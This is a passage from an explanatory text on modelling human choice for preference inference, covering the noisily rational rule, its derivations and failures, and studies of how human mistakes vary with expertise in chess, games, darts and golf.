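Only the ratio of value to τ affects the probabilities. A driver with *w* = 5 and τ = 3.5 takes the permitted route on about 70% of trips, and so does a driver with *w* = 3 and τ = 1.2. An observer would need to see more than one kind of choice to tell them apart. Measuring everything in seconds instead of minutes makes τ sixty times larger but doesn't change the driver's behaviour. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, therefore calls claims about the right temperature empty until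 the scale of the rewards is fixed.

### Where the rule comes from

In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing things senses each one with some random error and picks whichever seems greater at that moment. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a similar model for people with limited time or ability to tell options apart, such as a chess player who is short of time. Each option's value gets its own normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, and the person takes the option with the higher total. The better of two options then wins with probability Φ(*d* / (√2 σ)), where *d* is the difference between their values and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They also describe a variant in which a person may decline to choose when two options differ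 by less than σ. Forcing a choice in that case produces noisy data, and a driver with *w* = 2.1 who has to turn one way or the other is in much the same position.

The mathematical psychologist Luce started from probabilities instead of noise. In his 1959 model, every option has a positive desirability, and a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the options' total desirability. This becomes the noisily rational rule if we also assume that desirability is the exponential of reward, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues explain in *LESS is More* (2020).

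The economist Daniel McFadden connected Luce's rule to the economic theory of choice. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), he describes a household that chooses the home with the highest utility. Researchers can calculate part of this utility from data such as price and distance from work, but they can't observe the rest. If the unobserved parts are independent across homes and follow the extreme-value distribution, under which the chance of a value no greater than *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)), the household's choices follow the noisily rational rule exactly.

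In this account the household always chooses the best home, and its choices look random only because the researcher doesn't know everything that affects them. Similarly, a driver who takes the shortcut only when carrying frozen food could seem to choose at random to an observer who never sees the cargo. Low expertise would produce the same formula, but the randomness would come from the person's mistakes. Treating τ as a measure of expertise is therefore an extra assumption, which the formula's fit alone can't support.

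McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended this approach to games, where the value of an action depends on what other people do. In their model, all players choose noisily according to expected utility and expect the others to do the same. In equilibrium, players' expectations about each other match the actual choice probabilities. With the logit form, as the error shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

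McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from many experiments, but *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) later showed that a good fit may mean little. Without further assumptions about the noise, the general model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type. The logit form with one τ for everybody is much easier to refute, because no positive τ will fit people who regularly take the worse of two actions more often than the better one.

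### The conditions that single out the exponential

The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice, since many other functions also rise with value. Pitis derives it from two conditions on how somebody chooses. The main one is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which in Luce's version means that the odds between two actions stay the same whatever else is available. Pitis makes this stronger by requiring that the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two actions. The other condition, monotonicity, is that a better action always gets a higher probability. With at least three actions, the argument runs as follows:

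1. Let *r*(*d*) be the odds in favour of an action that is better by *d*. Because of independence, the same function *r* applies to every pair of actions.
2. Suppose the permitted route is better than a farm track by 1 minute, and the farm track is better than the shortcut by 2. Odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of the permitted route against the shortcut are *r*(1) × *r*(2). But the permitted route is better than the shortcut by 3 minutes, so these odds are also *r*(3).
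3. The same holds for any two differences, which means that *r* turns sums into products. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, so *r*(*d*) = exp(*d*/τ) for some positive τ.
4. If every pair of actions has these odds, the probabilities follow the noisily rational rule.

At τ = 1, for example, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for a difference of 1 minute, 7.4 to 1 for 2 minutes, and 20.1 to 1 for 3 minutes. Apart from rounding, the odds for 3 minutes are the product of the odds for 1 and 2 minutes. The conditions don't determine τ.

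With two actions there is no chain, so the proof breaks down at step 2. Thurstone's normal noise then satisfies the conditions as well as the exponential does. The driver has had only two routes so far, so the axioms give an observer no reason to prefer one formula to the other.

Pitis offers the conditions as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people choose. Each condition could be false as a description of people. For example, if the odds depend only on differences, a one-minute difference matters as much on a two-hour trip as on a three-minute trip. Someone who thinks in proportions will break that condition.

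*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions two other ways to derive the same formula. One is to find the most random distribution of choices that still matches certain features of the observed behaviour. The other is to suppose that people have to spend effort to find out which option is best. A beginner would plausibly need more effort to do this, so the second derivation fits the idea of expertise better than McFadden's does. Still, none of these derivations is a measurement of people's choices.

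### Two near-identical routes beside a third

Independence from irrelevant alternatives fails when some of the options are nearly the same. The permitted route and the shortcut are worth the same to the driver with *w* = 2, so the rule gives each of them 50%. If someone paints a white line down the middle of the shortcut and the observer lists the left and right lanes as separate actions, all three actions have the same value and the rule gives each a third. The predicted share of trips across the restricted area then rises from 50% to 67%, only because the shortcut is now listed as two actions.

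The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's theory in 1960 with an example about records, which *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) repeats. The options are one recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same piece by Beethoven. Suppose somebody chooses the Debussy three times out of five when offered it with either one of the Beethovens. Under Luce's rule, they should choose it only three times out of seven when offered all three. But one would expect a person who likes Debussy to go on choosing it three times out of five, and to divide the remaining choices between the two Beethovens.

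The mistake also leads to wrong estimates of what people want. If the paint changes nothing and the driver still crosses on half the trips, an observer who lists three actions sees the permitted route chosen 50% of the time and each lane 25%. To explain these 2 to 1 odds, the observer must conclude that the permitted route is better than either lane by τ × ln 2. With τ = 2 that is 1.4 minutes, so the observer will estimate *w* as 3.4 when it is 2.

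McFadden's solution is the nested logit model, which groups similar options together. If *V* stands for action value divided by τ, with the permitted route as option 1 and the lanes as options 2 and 3, then:

P(permitted) = exp(*V*₁) / (exp(*V*₁) + [exp(*V*₂/(1−σ)) + exp(*V*₃/(1−σ))]^(1−σ))

Here σ, unrelated to the σ of the normal noise, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike the two lanes are. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the plain rule. When all three values are equal, the permitted route gets 33% at σ = 0, 41% at σ = 0.5, and close to 50% as σ approaches 1, where the lanes count as one option. Within the restricted area, the driver chooses between lanes by the noisily rational rule with a lower temperature, (1 − σ)τ. The lower temperature makes sense because whatever makes the driver misjudge one lane will probably make them misjudge the other in the same way, so even a small real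 difference between the lanes should determine the choice.

An observer can estimate σ from data, but has to decide beforehand which options belong together. This is easy for two lanes, but much harder for all the paths that a hand or a robot could take through a room, because there are no clear boundaries between groups of similar paths. Bobu and colleagues therefore don't use groups. They divide the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are, so that many near-duplicates together count for little more than one path.

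They tested this on 77 people online, who picked a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Since the researchers couldn't know the participants' preferences, they first offered one group a left path and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were much like the original right path. Based on the first group's choices, the plain rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, while the corrected rule predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. This is clear evidence against the plain rule, but the second group had only 37 people, so the test can't show whether the small drop from 47.5% was real.

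### Choices that lead to further choices

A trip usually involves many choices in a row, and the value of turning left now depends on what the driver will do later. In the plain rule, researchers commonly calculate action values as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, in the 2020 study of people steering robots, used a different calculation, which gives what they call soft values. It works backwards from the end of the task:

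1. Once the task is over, the soft value is 0.
2. For each action in an earlier situation, the soft action value is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next situation, averaged over the situations that might follow. (The study also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The example below leaves it out.)
3. The soft value of a situation is τ × log Σ exp(soft action value / τ), adding up over all the actions available there.
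4. Steps 2 and 3 are repeated for earlier situations. If the person can return to a situation, the calculation goes round all of them until the numbers stop changing.
5. The probability of an action is exp((soft action value − soft value) / τ). This is the noisily rational rule with soft action values in place of ordinary ones.
6. The probability of a whole record of behaviour is the product of the probabilities of the choices in it.

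Suppose the driver can go east or north at a junction. Going east takes 1 minute and leads to a single road, which takes another 7. Going north also takes 1 minute but leads to a fork, where either of two roads takes another 7. Every route takes 8 minutes, so the ordinary action values are both −8, and the plain rule gives east and north a probability of 50% each.

With τ = 1, the soft value at the fork is log(2 × exp(−7)), which is −6.3. The soft action value is then −7.3 for north and −8 for east, so the driver goes north two times in three. At the fork, the driver takes each road half the time, so each of the three complete routes has a probability of one third.

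Carreno-Medrano and colleagues prefer soft values because these count every way of reaching the goal. In the plain rule, the value of going north depends only on the best way to continue from there, so a second road that is just as good adds nothing. Counting every way is meant to keep the model from labelling people as novices just because they use a different strategy.

But soft values bring back the problem of the painted line. If the two roads after the fork are two lanes of one road, the driver should go north half the time, but the calculation still gives two thirds. The advantage described above depends on the alternatives differing in some way that matters to the person.

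The formula can also misdescribe beginners, because under step 3 an extra option always raises the soft value of a situation, even when the option is bad. Suppose one road at a fork takes 7 minutes, the other takes 17, and the driver is a beginner with τ = 5. This driver takes the slow road 12% of the time, which adds 1.2 minutes on average compared with a single 7-minute road. Yet the soft value of the fork is −6.4, higher than the single road's −7. The formula therefore predicts that the driver leans towards the fork, while a beginner who knows that they take wrong turnings might sensibly avoid it.

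An observer could instead define the value of the fork as the average over what this driver will actually do there, −8.2 minutes. The soft value is higher than this average by τ times the entropy of the driver's choice, which measures how evenly the choice is spread over the options. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose for oneself, but assumes that choice has value without explaining why. The interpretation seems reasonable if a person can use the freedom to adapt to new information. If a beginner's apparent randomness is just error, it's hard to see why they should value it. In all of these calculations, the modelled driver still plans to the end of the trip with a correct map, which a beginner may not do.

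### The best action, except for slips

A simple alternative to the noisily rational rule is the constant-slip rule, which computer scientists call ε-greedy. The person takes the best action, except that with a fixed probability ε they pick an available action at random. Unlike the noisily rational rule, this makes serious mistakes as likely as minor ones. The table compares the two rules with Thurstone's normal noise, after adjusting all three so that the person takes the worse of two options 27% of the time when it loses them 1 minute.

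| Loss from the worse option | Noisily rational (τ = 1) | Normal noise (σ = 1.15) | Constant slip (ε = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 minutes | 5% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 minutes | 0.7% | 0.1% | 27% |

An observer can therefore tell the constant-slip rule from the others by watching the same driver on days with detours of different lengths. Telling the noisily rational rule from normal noise is much harder, because they differ mainly in how often people make very bad mistakes, which are rare under both.

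The constant-slip rule fails both of Pitis's conditions. It breaks monotonicity because a person who slips is as likely to take a disastrous action as the second-best one. It breaks independence because a new best action changes the odds between the old ones. In the table, the driver favours the permitted route over the shortcut by 2.7 to 1. If a new road better than both opens, the driver will take either old route only by slipping, so the odds between them fall to 1 to 1.

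Even so, the constant-slip rule may describe some mistakes better. The chance that the driver's thumb slips on the joystick probably doesn't depend much on how many minutes are at stake. But when the driver is judging which route is quicker, a large difference should be easier to notice than a small one.

Using the wrong rule can badly distort an estimate. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes 10 minutes apart on a hundred trips, and takes the worse one once because of a slip of the thumb. An observer who fits the noisily rational rule to these trips gets a τ of 2.2. The observer would then expect the driver to choose correctly only 61% of the time between routes 1 minute apart, although the slip is no evidence that the driver would find that choice hard. An observer who expects both kinds of mistake can combine the two rules, but must then estimate a second number.

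### β can mean τ or 1/τ

Many papers use β for the parameter that controls randomness in the rule, but they define it differently. For Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, β is the temperature, so it equals τ. They use values of 5 and 10 for low expertise, 0.5 and 1 for medium, and 0.01 and 0.09 for high. For Pitis, β is the inverse, 1/τ, so a higher value means better choices. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, call β a "temperature constant", but the proficient users in their simulations have high β, so their β is also 1/τ.

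Confusing τ with 1/τ can make a novice look like an expert. With options 1 minute apart, a person with β = 10 takes the better one 52% of the time if β means τ, and 99.995% of the time if β means 1/τ. The word "temperature" isn't enough to tell which is meant, so it's safer to check in the formula whether β multiplies the value or divides it.

Some papers have no such symbol. Bobu and colleagues, for example, write the rule as the exponential of the reward alone. This is the same as setting τ to 1, so the size of the rewards determines how random the choices are.

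Converting β to τ doesn't make the numbers from two papers comparable if the papers measure value in different units. Jeon and colleagues simulated users with β as high as 1,000, which is a τ of 0.001, and measured value as the squared distance between the robot and where the user wanted it. For a driver whose value is measured in minutes, a τ of 0.001 would mean almost never making a mistake that wastes even one second.

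## Finding out which mistakes low expertise produces

Every formula for choice implies something about the mistakes people make. Under the noisily rational rule, people can mistakenly choose any available action but make worse mistakes less often, and a beginner differs from an expert only in having a higher τ. If real beginners make different kinds of mistakes, an observer who uses the rule will misinterpret their actions. The observer therefore needs evidence about the mistakes beginners make, which requires a way to recognise a mistake. Researchers have either compared people's choices with a known best answer or looked for contradictions between one person's choices.

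### Chess endings that computers have solved

Usually nobody knows for certain which move in a chess game is best, but computers have solved every position with up to six pieces. The solution is a very large table, which programmers built by working backwards from positions where the game is over. For each position, it records whether the player to move will win, draw or lose if both sides play perfectly.

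Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used this table to judge the moves of real players. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the player's result in the table, for example by turning a won position into a draw. They left out lost positions, where no move can make things worse. Using a chess program to evaluate ordinary positions would have given them far more data, but a program may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, so it's unclear that a player who chose the lower-rated move made a mistake.

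The moves came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about 1 million international tournament games. Restricting these to positions with six pieces or fewer gave 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top-level players. Each player had an Elo rating, which is calculated from the results of their games. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and only the world's best exceed about 2500. Because ratings depend on the results of whole games, comparing them with blunders in endings is less circular than the comparison in the kitting study, where both measures counted actions.

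Blunders became consistently rarer as ratings rose, among both amateurs and top players, though the decline slowed at higher ratings. This strongly supports the claim that low expertise makes poor choices more likely, at least on average.

But the position mattered more than the player. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger in a position by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that somebody moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that. A simple formula describes them quite well, in which a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder. With *n* legal moves, of which *b* are blunders:

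P(blunder) = *b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*)

The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the top players. For a position with ten legal moves, the formula gives these blunder rates:

| Blunders among the ten moves | Random mover | Amateurs (*c* = 15) | Top players (*c* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 9 | 90% | 38% | 8% |

If every blunder lost the same amount *L*, the formula would be the noisily rational rule with *c* = exp(*L*/τ), and the top players' τ would be about 0.6 times the amateurs'. The formula is cruder than the rule because it treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning a win into a loss.

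Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 did in positions where the share of possible moves that were blunders was 0.2 higher. This 600-point gap in skill is large, since the rating formula predicts that the stronger player will average about 0.97 points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often when nine in ten possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when three in ten were.

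An observer who counts mistakes without looking at the situations will therefore misjudge people. A robot driver who works at awkward junctions may have a worse record than a beginner on straight roads. Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on the players' ratings were 55% accurate, and those based on measures of the position's difficulty were 75% accurate. Adding ratings to difficulty did not improve accuracy. Ratings became useful only when the researchers held the exact position fixed, with 62% accuracy on average over 25 common positions.

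Amateurs blundered much more when they had only a few seconds left, but beyond about ten seconds, extra time on the clock made little difference on average. Stronger players gained more from extra time than weaker ones. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position, probably because people think longest when they don't know what to do. A long pause is therefore not good evidence of a careful, reliable choice.

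### Positions where stronger players blunder more

Some endings occur thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different ratings in the same position. As rating increased, the blunder rate fell in many positions, hardly changed in several, and rose in several others, though the researchers had expected it to fall in all of them.

The players were not giving something up for a later advantage. In the examples of the last kind, the player to move had a certain win and could at worst draw, so throwing away the win could gain them nothing.

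These positions contradict the usual form of the noisily rational rule, in which everybody values the moves correctly and expertise only lowers τ. Under that rule, a stronger player must choose the best move at least as often as a weaker one, so something else changes with expertise in these positions. Perhaps improving players learn a rule of thumb that is right in most endings but wrong in these, while weaker players, who haven't learned it, sometimes find the right move by chance. This is a guess, as the researchers offer no explanation. The positions are a small selection from the most common ones, so they don't cast doubt on the overall trend.

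### Predicting the moves of weaker players

Later studies used ordinary positions, where researchers need a chess program to evaluate the moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict what people will play. They also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test moves were blunders. The network was right 67.7% of the time when it had only the board, and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, their remaining time and the program's evaluation of the position. Another network predicted whether more than 10% of the people who faced a common position had blundered, and was right 76.9% of the time.

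So much of human error is predictable from the situation alone. This alone isn't evidence against random choice, because people who choose at random also blunder more when more blunders are available.

The Maia networks that predict moves give a better test. Each of the nine was trained on 12 million games between players in one rating range. If weaker players had the same favourite moves as stronger players and only strayed from them more often, a network trained on strong players would predict weak players' moves as well as a network trained on weak players. But the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46% of the moves of players rated 1100, while the network trained on players rated 1100 did best on players rated 1200, predicting 50.8% of their moves. Those two networks picked the same move in 65% of positions. So beginners share most of their favourite moves with strong players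 but also have some of their own, including bad ones.

Newer programs predict human moves better, but they still predict weak players' moves less accurately than strong players'. In the preprint *Otter* (August 2026), Tarun Kumar S tested a program on 1.1 million positions from online games. It correctly predicted 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4% of moves by players rated 1900 to 1999.

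The lower figure could mean that beginners choose more randomly, or that each beginner repeats their own mistakes and the program can't tell the players apart. Some of the apparent randomness was also predictable with more information. The program's accuracy rose by 7 to 8 percentage points in every rating band when it had the last 20 moves and the state of the clock as well as the board.

Tarun Kumar S also reports, without giving figures, that the program predicts blunders less often than people make them. This is because each particular blunder is rare, so a program trained to match what people usually play will favour a sensible move even where somebody goes badly wrong. A model can predict most of a beginner's choices and still be poor at predicting the ones that matter for measuring expertise, so an observer who wants to learn about mistakes can't rely on its overall accuracy.

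### Contradictions between a person's own choices

Outside solved games, there is often no agreed best answer because it depends on what the person wants. But some sets of choices don't fit any preference. Suppose a driver accepts a 4-minute detour on Monday to stay out of the restricted area, then refuses a 3-minute detour on Tuesday that would also avoid it. No single value of *w* fits both choices, so if the driver's preference hasn't changed, an observer can tell that at least one choice was a mistake without knowing *w*.

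*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues 2013), a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, applied economists' general version of this test to ordinary adults. The participants were 1,182 members of an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts. In every round the computer drew a new line of possible divisions, and adding a point to one account usually meant giving up more or less than one point in the other. Only one account would pay out, with equal chances for each. At the end the computer picked one round, and the person received €0.25 for every point in the account that paid.

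Here is a contradiction of the kind they looked for. In one round, a person can put up to 100 points in the blue account, up to 50 in the red, or any mixture in between, and chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are swapped, and the same person chooses 40 blue and 20 red.

1. In the first round, 40 blue and 20 red would have used only 80% of the budget. The person passed it over, so they seem to prefer 20 blue and 40 red.
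2. In the second round, 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 80% of the budget. The person passed that over too, so they seem to prefer 40 blue and 20 red.
3. Both can't be true of somebody with one fixed preference who would rather have more points than fewer.

The consistency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the fraction of each budget that remains after shrinking all budgets by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradictions. In the example, shrinking both budgets to 80% makes each rejected option cost exactly as much as the reduced budget, which removes the contradiction, so the index is 0.8. A person who never contradicts themselves scores 1.

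The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. In an earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, the average was 0.954. Within the Dutch sample, people with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes, and old participants scored 5.1 points lower than young ones.

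Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. When the person in charge of the household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth. This link held after they controlled for income, education and occupation, and it barely changed when they added income from earlier years. They take it as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, which would affect saving as well as choices in the experiment. That is plausible, and the link would be hard to explain if the scores only measured how carefully people used a computer mouse. But the study didn't test whether making people more consistent increases their wealth, so managing money may also make people more consistent.

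A person can score perfectly on the index and still choose badly. Somebody who always puts every point in the blue account never contradicts themselves, but in many rounds the red account would have given them more points with the same chance of winning. To catch this, Choi and colleagues relied on the two accounts being equally likely to pay. A person who accepts 20 blue and 40 red in one round should be as happy with 40 blue and 20 red when the limits are swapped. When they added the mirror image of every choice to each person's record and recalculated the index, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This drop depends on the assumption that people don't care which colour pays them.

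Consistency is thus a weaker standard than correctness, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The driver who always takes the worse route at dusk passes a consistency test if the observer treats dusk as a different situation. Even the reversed driver, who wants to cross and succeeds only at dusk, would pass.

A low score also doesn't identify the cause. Choi and colleagues mention that people may miscalculate, carry out an intended choice wrongly, or use a simple rule to save effort. Or their preferences may shift during the experiment, perhaps because they start to compare payments with a different amount. A shift in preferences needn't be a mistake, and the other causes call for different models.

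### Four sources of mistakes

The table gives four ways in which somebody with little expertise can go wrong, and how a modeller can represent each of them.

| Source | What the modeller changes | How the mistakes look |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Raises τ | Scattered over the options, and rarer when they cost more |
| Short planning | Values each action by looking only a few steps ahead | Repeated wherever the important consequences come later than that |
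| False belief | Values each action by what the person thinks it does | Repeated in the same direction until the person learns the truth |
| Clumsy execution | Treats the choice as an aim, with a spread of results around it | Scattered around the target |

A beginner may suffer from all four at once. The usual assumption is random choice, which the noisily rational rule expresses. This assumption fits well with the fall in blunders as ratings rise, but it doesn't explain the positions where stronger players blunder more or the particular bad moves that weaker players favour.

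### Planning too few steps ahead

Suppose a driver with *w* = 1 compares the two routes. The shortcut saves 2 minutes, so it looks better by 1 minute. But a barrier past its third junction takes 4 minutes to open, which makes the shortcut worse by 3 minutes. A driver who thinks only two junctions ahead doesn't account for the barrier. With τ = 1, this driver takes the shortcut on 73% of trips, and a driver who thinks three junctions ahead takes it on 5%.

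Lowering τ makes the short-sighted driver choose more carefully, but it also makes their record worse, because with τ close to 0 they take the shortcut every time. Their mistakes are systematic, and they will stop making them only if they look further ahead.

To write this as a formula, let *k* be the number of steps the person looks ahead and *Q*ₖ(*a*) the value they find for action *a* within those steps. The person may look further on some occasions than on others, so the modeller adds up over the possibilities:

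P(*a*) = Σₖ P(*k*) × exp(*Q*ₖ(*a*) / τ) / Σ exp(*Q*ₖ(*b*) / τ)

Here P(*k*) is the probability that the person looks *k* steps ahead, and the denominator sums over all available actions *b*. If the driver looks two junctions ahead on half the trips and three on the other half, they take the shortcut on 39% of trips.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas proposed a general model of this type in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). They call *k* the person's inference budget, meaning the amount of calculation the person does before acting. They object that the noisily rational rule depends only on how good an action is, and not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, somebody in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to work out, even though that route is no longer than in a maze where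 it is easy. Under the noisily rational rule, the choice should be the same in both mazes.

The first test of the model used simulated travellers in a maze, who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the travellers' moves, compared with 20% for the noisily rational rule. That rule estimated much the same temperature for all five budgets. Conditions were ideal, because the simulated travellers planned in exactly the way the model assumes. With people, including chess players, the model did as well as the noisily rational rule or better, and its estimated budgets were higher for more expert players.

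A board game provides more direct evidence about what changes with practice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They modelled a player as somebody who scores a position by counting certain patterns, looks ahead along the most promising lines, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. From each player's moves, they estimated how far ahead the player looks, how often the player overlooks something, and how accurately the player judges a position.

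Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their Elo ratings in the game rose by about 90 points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to looking further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. They estimate that the players lost about 7 points because their judgements became slightly less accurate. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time doesn't explain why they planned further ahead. The pattern was similar among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games each, except that their judgements of positions also improved. They had started out worse at judging positions than the people in the laboratory, so they had more room to improve.

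Estimates of planning depth depend on the model. The researchers' model gives four to six moves, which is more than players report. They think this is partly because the model keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they changed this, the estimates were lower but still increased with practice.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time the players planned further ahead, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more, which cancelled out the gain.

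Psychologists have long debated whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead, and Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, treat the study as a contribution to that debate. The results allow a role for both. Stronger players were better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising patterns faster lets them examine more positions in the same time.

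However, shortening a strong chess program's search doesn't make it play like a beginner. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited Stockfish, a leading chess program, to searching between 1 and 15 steps ahead. Every version matched stronger players' moves better than weaker players' moves, and the version that searched furthest was the best at predicting nearly everyone, including weak players. A beginner who looks two moves ahead also misjudges the resulting positions, whereas Stockfish evaluates them by rules that experts wrote, even when its search is short.

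### A false belief about the shortcut

Some people plan well from wrong information. Suppose a driver with *w* = 5.15 and τ = 1 thinks the shortcut saves 6 minutes when it actually saves 2.

1. As the driver sees it, the permitted route is better by 5.15 − 6 = −0.85 minutes, so it's worse. The driver takes the shortcut with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)), which is 70%.
2. An observer who knows that the shortcut saves 2 minutes, and assumes that the driver knows it too, looks for a *w* that explains the 70%. This requires *w* − 2 = −0.85, so the observer concludes that *w* = 1.15.
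3. Now somebody tells the driver the correct time. The permitted route becomes better by 5.15 − 2 = 3.15 minutes, and the driver takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3.15)), which is 96%.

The observer's estimate implies that the driver will keep taking the permitted route on 30% of trips even after the news. Before the news, both accounts fit the record exactly. They differ only about what the driver would do with better information, which is what a helper most needs to know. Someone who believes the estimate of 1.15 will think the driver hardly minds crossing the restricted area, and may well program the robot to cross it.

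Measured by the true travel time, each shortcut was a mistake equivalent to losing 3.15 minutes. Very few of these mistakes came from randomness, since an informed driver with the same τ would take the shortcut on only 4% of trips.

Watching the driver choose between routes of other lengths may not reveal the error either. A driver who overestimates every saving by 4 minutes will make the same choices as an informed driver whose *w* is 4 minutes lower, whatever the length of the detour.

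An observer who already knows a person's goal can infer that person's beliefs from their actions. *Inferring Learners' Knowledge From Their Actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2015) does this for educational games, where the designer sets the task. Its model assumes that learners plan sensibly towards the goal, given their own beliefs about what each action does, and infers the beliefs that best explain their actions. In two laboratory experiments with a simple environment, the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. The researchers also used it to give learners feedback while they played, and applied it to data from an existing educational game.

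The same method works for the driver if the observer knows that *w* = 5.15, perhaps because the driver said so. Suppose the driver takes the shortcut on seven trips out of ten. A driver who thinks it saves 6 minutes is more than ten million times as likely to do this as a driver who knows it saves 2. If the observer doesn't know *w*, they can't tell from the same ten trips whether the driver has a false belief or weak concern.

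### Hands that miss the target

Clumsy execution differs from the other sources of mistakes because a person may choose perfectly and still get a poor result. It also means that the best choice depends on how accurately the person can carry it out. In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor (2011) worked out where players of different accuracy should aim. The highest score for one dart is 60, from the narrow treble ring in the 20 segment, and many players aim there whatever their accuracy. But the segments on either side of 20 are 1 and 5, so a less accurate player may score more by aiming elsewhere.

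Suppose a darts player hits the segment they aim at a third of the time, and their other darts are divided equally between its two neighbours. If we ignore doubles and trebles, aiming at 20 gives an average of (20 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 8.7 points. Aiming at 19, which lies between 3 and 7, gives (19 + 3 + 7) / 3 = 9.7, so a player this inaccurate should aim at 19 rather than 20.

The full calculation in the paper treats the landing point as the aiming point plus normally distributed error. For each possible target, the expected score is the average over all the places where the dart might land:

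*Q*(target) = Σ P(landing place | target, σ) × score of that place

where σ is the thrower's spread. For a very accurate thrower the best target is the treble 20. As σ increases, the best target jumps to the treble 19, then moves in towards the middle of the board, ending up slightly below and to the left of the bullseye. The paper also shows how to estimate a player's spread from their scores alone, after a series of throws at the centre, and produces a personal map of the best places to aim.

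A judge who marks every thrower by the expert's target would therefore count the inaccurate thrower's best choice as a mistake. Judging the beginner who loses 4 minutes at the narrow gate by the expert's route would likewise count the shortcut as a mistake, although it is the better route for that beginner. If that beginner takes the permitted route anyway, they have made a mistake about the route as well as steering badly.

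If dart players want the highest average score, those who aim at the treble 20 regardless of their accuracy make this second mistake. They misjudge how accurate they are, or don't realise that their accuracy should affect where they aim. An observer can tell poor aim from a poor choice of target only by knowing what the person was aiming at. This is easier to find out in darts, where a player can name the target before throwing, than with a joystick.

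### Systematic errors among professionals

Experience removes many mistakes, but it does not remove all of them. Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, studied more than 2.5 million putts by professional golfers on the PGA Tour, using laser measurements of where the ball lay. A tournament golfer's result depends on total strokes over all the holes. Each hole also has a par, the number of strokes that a good player should need. A putt for par would finish the hole in exactly that number, and a putt for birdie would finish it in one fewer. Missing either putt adds a stroke to the total, so a golfer who cares about the total should try equally hard at both.

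The golfers holed putts for birdie about 2 percentage points less often than comparable putts for par, and they hit them less hard. Pope and Schweitzer explain this by loss aversion, the tendency behind the example of the $300 and the gamble. Golfers treat a score above par as a loss and try harder to avoid it than to gain a birdie. The effect appeared even among the best players in the world, despite large prizes and years of practice.

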